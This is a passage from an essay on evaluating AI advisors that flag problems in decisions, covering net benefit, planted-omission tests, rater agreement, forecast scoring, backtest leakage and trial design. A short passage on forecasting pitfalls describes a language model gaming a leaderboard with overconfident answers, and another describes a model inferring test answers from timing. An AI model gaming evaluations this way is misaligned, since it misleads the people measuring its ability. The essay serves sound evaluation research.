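The same advisor harms one user and helps another. The last two rows use the rates at which students in Tao and colleagues' study accepted sound and flawed suggestions, first without and then with a written reason for each choice. Those students were judging research proposals, so the figures are only an illustration, but an office procedure such as requiring written reasons could plausibly determine whether an advisor is worth having.

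With these numbers, a user gains on average only if the share of true warnings they heed is more than 1.5 times the share of false ones. Someone who can't tell them apart heeds the same share of both and loses on average. Checking the warnings can help, but it takes time. This advisor warns about 51% of plans, so the careful user's gain of 3 disappears if checking each warning takes time worth about 5.9. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that designers should account for this kind of burden when they measure an advisor's value.

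Medical researchers use a close relative of this formula, called net benefit, to judge diagnostic tests:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients and pₜ is the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the launch example the threshold is one in six, so a needless delay counts a fifth as much as a missed flaw. Heeding every warning gives 0.06 − 0.45 × 0.2 = −0.03, which is the same loss of 3 when a flawed launch costs 100. An organisation that can't put a price on its failures can therefore still use the method if it can say how much risk would make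 it delay.

### The gap between good advice and good decisions

Testing the advisor without users would be easier, but real users often get far less value from an AI's output than they could. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines that potential value as the amount the output would reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. Good's theorem implies that this value can't be negative. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. The decisions of people who saw the predictions contained only about 30%.

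Advice can also change what people do before they decide. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to pay for. Because the advice affects that choice, it may or may not improve the final decision. The formula above leaves out any flaw that officials miss because the advice led them to end their own search early. To measure that loss, researchers have to compare decisions made from start to finish with and without the advisor.

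Different measures cover different parts of the problem.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of novelty and relevance | Whether points are new to the readers and seem to matter | Whether they are true or important |
| Planted omissions | Catch rate and, with some sound cases, false-warning rate | Whether people would heed the warnings |
| Blind ratings of decision quality | Whether the written reasoning improved | Whether the choice was right |
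| Forecast accuracy | Whether beliefs moved closer to the truth | Whether the change affected a choice |
| Real outcomes | Whether decisions turned out better | Much at all, unless there are many decisions |

### Ratings of novelty and relevance

The easiest test is to ask experts whether an advisor's points are new and relevant. Research on AI-generated ideas gives some reason to distrust their answers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language technology. Each received an idea at random, written either by a human expert or by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects out of ten.

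Before anyone tried the ideas, experts rated the AI ideas as more novel and more likely to be effective than the human ones. After people tried them, the AI ideas' average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while the human ideas' score stayed at 4.8. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas had clearly lost their lead. Ratings from before and after the ideas were tried were mostly only weakly related.

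Most warnings are easier to check than a research idea, so the drop might be smaller for an advisor. Still, a warning that the main supplier could fail sounds important until someone finds that three others could deliver the same part within a week. Raters should therefore score relevance again after someone has looked into the warning. To measure novelty, decision-makers should write down their own concerns before they see the advisor's, because people easily believe that they would have thought of something anyway.

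### Planting omissions

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, so an organisation could gain a lot by using several. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the reviews raised the possibility that there were others.

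The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked how many of the others were right, so the test can't distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one that objects to everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked each of the 316 possible mistakes that an AI had flagged in 60 published papers to see how many were real, and separately planted 90 mistakes to see how many the AI would catch.

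*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers, with and without planted errors. The 357 planted errors had three levels of severity, from subtle (such as a small mismatch between a number in the summary and the same number in the text) to blatant (such as percentages that added up to more than 100). On the copies without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Three leading models given identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught, so a test of one advisor is weak evidence about another.

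A ministry could adapt this method to its own decisions. Suppose it has 40 old proposals for buying companies, with the supporting documents. In 20 of them, a tester deletes one important point from the proposal, such as a lawsuit against the company, but leaves it in the documents. The advisor should raise the missing point in those 20 and have little to say about the other 20. Someone other than the advisor's builder should keep the record of the deletions, in line with IARPA's plan to have an independent team test REASON.

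It is hard to remove a fact from a document without leaving traces. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a test from medical consultations in which one fact was missing from the notes. They had hoped to use clinicians' existing notes as the answer key, but all 98 they checked differed materially from the consultation transcripts, so they listed the facts in each transcript instead. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere. The gap must also be hidden, because language models in *AbsenceBench* (2025) did substantially better when a placeholder marked the missing text. A proposal whose paragraph numbers skip from six to eight would therefore make the test too easy.

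Testers who use an AI to mark the results face the same weakness. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges scored a flawed note below its intact version 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing, where chance would give 50%. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the better of two versions of this method detected only 37% of notes with omissions. A tester should therefore tell the AI judge what the planted omission is and ask whether the advisor raised it, rather than ask whether the advisor missed anything.

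Tests that use planted omissions can only include problems the testers have thought of. The most valuable advisor would find problems that nobody had thought of, and even better-constructed tests of this kind couldn't measure that ability.

### How far raters agree

Blind ratings can measure whether an advisor improved the reasoning behind a decision, if the raters agree on what good reasoning is. US intelligence agencies have official standards for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires reports to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue clearly, among other things.

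Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, asked postgraduate students to apply the standards to reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured agreement between raters on a scale where a value near 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Students who had only read the instructions scored 0.29. A second group, who first practised together for 45 minutes, scored 0.61. That comparison used only ten reports, so the true figure could be almost anywhere from no agreement to very good agreement. A scoring system that weighted some standards more heavily gave a lower figure of 0.49.

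In *Better Together*, a larger study with firmer results, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave 15 raters two hours of training and had each score the same 64 reports.

| Raters averaged for each report | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single rater's score therefore poorly predicts another's, and Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three raters. Dropping the standard on charts and other visual material raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. The raters had humanities degrees and no intelligence experience, so professionals might agree more. But the reports were invented, and real ones are harder to judge.

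When raters agree less, a trial needs more reports. The number needed is roughly proportional to one divided by the agreement figure, so a trial needs about 2.7 times as many reports with one rater per report as it would with perfect ratings, and about 1.6 times as many with three. Big decisions are scarce and raters are cheap by comparison, so paying for more raters per report usually makes sense.

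Even when raters agree perfectly, they may be rewarding the wrong thing. A report gets credit for considering alternatives, so almost any advisor that supplies them will raise its score, even if the alternatives are far-fetched. Neither of these studies tested whether well-rated reports were more accurate. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the agencies' standards, like their analytic techniques, have not been systematically tested, and that some current practices may make analysis worse.

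### Scoring forecasts

Accuracy is easier to measure when people state probabilities. The Brier score for a forecast is:

(P − Y)²

P is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an official thinks a plan has a 14% chance of being flawed. An advisor's point raises this to 20%, and the plan turns out to be flawed. The official's score improves from (0.14 − 1)² = 0.74 to (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Because 20% is above the one-in-six threshold in the launch example, the official delays the plan and avoids a loss of 100. On a second flawed plan, another point raises the estimate from 60% to 90%. The score improves by more, from 0.16 to 0.01, but the official would have delayed that plan anyway, so the point is worth nothing.

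*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes this objection in medicine and favours net benefit, which accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. The Brier score is still a useful check on whether an advisor's points move beliefs in the right direction, especially when an organisation doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on those beliefs.

Scores from a few related questions can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked in 2023 to forecast American politics in 2025. The model thinks each party has an even chance of winning the presidency, so honest forecasts would all reflect that uncertainty. If it instead answers every question as though one party were certain to win, it has a 50% chance of doing terribly, but it is much more likely to come top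 than if it answered honestly.

### Why outcomes are hard to use

People ultimately want to know whether an advisor makes decisions turn out better, but small improvements take very large trials to detect. If an advisor reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 73,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300, because the required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had fewer than 5,000 patients in each group.

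These figures assume that cases are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees 94 patients and 1% of the variation in results comes from differences between clinicians, the trial would need 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93 times as many patients, or about 141,000 in each group.

A trial can include only dozens of strategic decisions, too few to reliably detect the improvement any plausible advisor would make. With 50 acquisitions in each group, half of which would normally fail, an advisor would have to reduce failures to about one in four for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

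Judging the decisions one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In the launch example, delaying is the right response to a warning from the more accurate advisor, yet 60% of those delays hold up sound plans. Once a minister has cancelled a plan, nobody may find out whether it was flawed, so an organisation can't easily count how many of the warnings it acted on were true.

Running the advisor silently avoids this last difficulty. The software records the warnings it would have given, nobody sees them, and the plans go ahead as usual. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers can record an algorithm's hidden recommendations in this way. The organisation can then count how many flawed plans and how many sound plans drew a warning. Someone may come to serious harm while a correct warning goes unseen,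 so a silent trial should have a rule for revealing the most urgent warnings.

### Replaying past decisions

Testing an advisor on past decisions avoids the wait for results. A tester gives the advisor the file as it stood on the day of the decision and compares its points with what happened next. The results can mislead if the advisor's training data covers the outcome. For example, if a current model questioned the uranium claim in the 2003 State of the Union draft, that wouldn't show it could have done so without hindsight, because its training data probably includes accounts of the forged documents.

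The choice of cases can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows its answer is about to be marked can work out that she didn't. If a test consists entirely of famous disasters, an advisor that warns about everything will get a perfect score. The test needs a realistic proportion of decisions that went well, and someone who doesn't know the outcomes should assemble the files. An inquiry's archive is a poor source because investigators have already picked out the documents that mattered.

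Search engines can leak later information more subtly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. The pages may be old, but the search engine could be ranking them using data from the pandemic. The training cutoffs that developers report aren't fully reliable either, so it is safer to use a model's release date as the limit.

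Even a slight leak of the result can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving a forecast part of the way towards the true result. If w is the fraction of the distance it moves, the Brier score, where lower is better, falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose a model would have given an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happened. Its score would have been 0.36. If remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

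Zhang and Stadie show that testers can't detect leaked answers just by checking whether a model does better on events from before the end of its training data than on later ones, though this is a common test. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training ended, so none could have memorised the answers, and four still did noticeably better on the earlier of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended, and that knowledge becomes less useful for later questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't separate this effect from leakage using scores alone and need an outside reference, such as a similar model that definitely hasn't seen the answers.

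*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably, because models can't identify when they learned something. It proposes software that checks the date behind each claim in the model's reasoning. *TEMPO* (2026) trained models to use only earlier information, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. It is safer to test the model on decisions it couldn't have read about, such as those in a company's unpublished records or those made after the model's release. To also test whether people would heed the warnings, the tester can give the same files to officials who don't know the cases.

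### Learning from many middling decisions

Governments make few decisions about war, but they make thousands about contracts, grants and loans, which is enough to measure an advisor's effect. These decisions are also important enough to need judgment. Suppose 20% of a department's contracts go badly over budget, and an advisor could reduce this to 17%. To detect that difference, a trial that randomly gave some contract teams the advisor would need about 2,600 contracts in each group, and more if contracts handled by the same team tend to have similar outcomes. A large department could run such a trial in a few years.

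Courts have already run a trial of this type. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) sets out a method for comparing a person alone, a person with AI, and an AI alone when researchers randomly choose which cases come with advice. The paper applies the method to a judge's real cases and finds that replacing the judge with an algorithm, whether a risk score or a language model, would have led to worse classification.

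An advisor that helps with contracts might not help in a war, where information is worse and an opponent is trying to mislead everyone. But if it can't improve ordinary decisions that have good records, there is little reason to trust it with harder ones.

An organisation can learn more from each decision by recording the provisional choice, the points that the advisor raised, the final choice and the point that changed it. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "yielding" for decisions in which someone follows a recommendation that they would otherwise have gone against. If advice never pushes people the other way, then:

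average effect = share of yielding decisions × average effect on those decisions

If the advisor changes 5% of contract decisions and overruns fall by one percentage point overall, overruns must have fallen by 20 points among the contracts it changed. Reviewers can use the log to find the changed decisions. If there were 50 out of 1,000, three raters could compare the first and final versions of each without knowing which was which. This would take a small fraction of the work of rating all 1,000.

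People may be wrong about which point changed their mind. To test this, the software could randomly withhold one non-urgent point in some cases to check whether fewer people change their choice. The log can't record a problem that the official would have found if the advisor's list hadn't looked complete. Only a comparison with people who had no advisor would reveal that.

### Effects of repeated use

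Most trials measure how people use an AI when it is new to them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that help people decide. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each, and only 18.6% of the trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use.

People may learn to tell when an advisor is wrong, come to trust it too much, or grow tired of it. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. To illustrate them, suppose an agency measures the share of good decisions after three months.

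| | Without the advisor today | With the advisor today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it before | 70% | 78% |
| Used it for three months | 66% | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain for a first-time user, here 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change after three months of use for someone who still has the advisor, here a loss of 4 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 4 points, which is what the agency gets by giving everyone the advisor permanently. The skilling effect is the change in how well people perform without the advisor. Here they have become 4 points worse, which would matter if the system failed during a crisis. A one-day trial would have measured only the immediate effect.

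To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. A simpler design randomly decides whether each case comes with advice, but then everyone gets some exposure to the algorithm, and habits carry over from one case to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, had also warned that an experiment's design can change how people respond to an algorithm.

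In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow an algorithm more the more they use it. In a long trial, the error in the estimated effect approaches:

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

Here p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the share of recommendations that are right, and β is how much seeing advice in every case adds to the chance that someone follows it. If half the cases come with advice, 90% of recommendations are right, and β is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. People who see advice only half the time form half the habit of following it, and with an algorithm this accurate, that habit improves their decisions. If people instead grow tired of wrong alerts, the same design makes the algorithm look better than it is.

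The double wedge needs many more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations with a habit half as strong, it gave a smaller overall error only when there were more than about 830 decision-makers. An agency with 60 analysts would do better to give some teams the advisor for a whole year and others none. It should pick teams that rarely talk to each other and haven't used the advisor before, or the comparison group may have learned from it too.

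The method also assumes that the algorithm recommends one action and stays the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models do neither, since they write free text that depends on the user's questions and can adapt to the user. A supplier may also replace the model during a year-long trial. The agency could insist on a fixed version for the trial and repeat the planted-omission test, which takes days, whenever it considers a new version.

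### What to compare the advisor with

The result of a trial depends on what the people without the advisor have instead.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No aid, but the same time to reconsider | Does the advisor help at all? |
| A checklist | Would a fixed list of questions do as well? |
| A human critic | Does the advisor add anything that a colleague couldn't? |
| A recommendation from the same AI | Do people decide better with considerations or with an answer? |
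| The AI alone | Does the person improve on the AI? |

Equal time matters because reconsidering a decision may itself improve it. The trial comparing doctors' diagnoses with an AI's couldn't rule this out.

A checklist is the comparison that vendors of AI advisors have the most reason to avoid. In Han and Martelaro's study, design students changed nearly as many ideas with a written guide as with an AI critic, and a written guide costs almost nothing. A good checklist for contracts might include questions about how often similar projects overran and who would lose money if the supplier failed. Tests have to show that an advisor adds something to such a checklist by reading the actual file.

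To compare an AI advisor with a human critic, researchers should give both the same documents and deadline. They can present both sets of objections in the same format without saying who wrote them, to test the content, or name the source to test how people would respond in practice. Both versions are worth running, since officials may dismiss a good point because it came from an AI.

When pointing out considerations is compared with recommending an option, the same model should give both kinds of advice. Otherwise, any difference in results may come from the models rather than the form of advice. The comparison with the AI alone requires the AI to choose an option, even if nobody intends to let it decide. If the AI makes better decisions alone than with a person, human control is making decisions worse, and the organisation should at least know by how much.

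Comparing the advisor with all five alternatives would take six groups, and the most useful comparisons need the most cases. Suppose a checklist alone would reduce overruns from 20% of contracts to 18%, and the advisor would reduce them to 17%. Showing that the advisor beats no aid would take about 2,600 contracts in each group, but showing that it beats the checklist would take about 22,700. Few organisations have that many, so most would have to use planted omissions and blind ratings to compare the advisor with the checklist.
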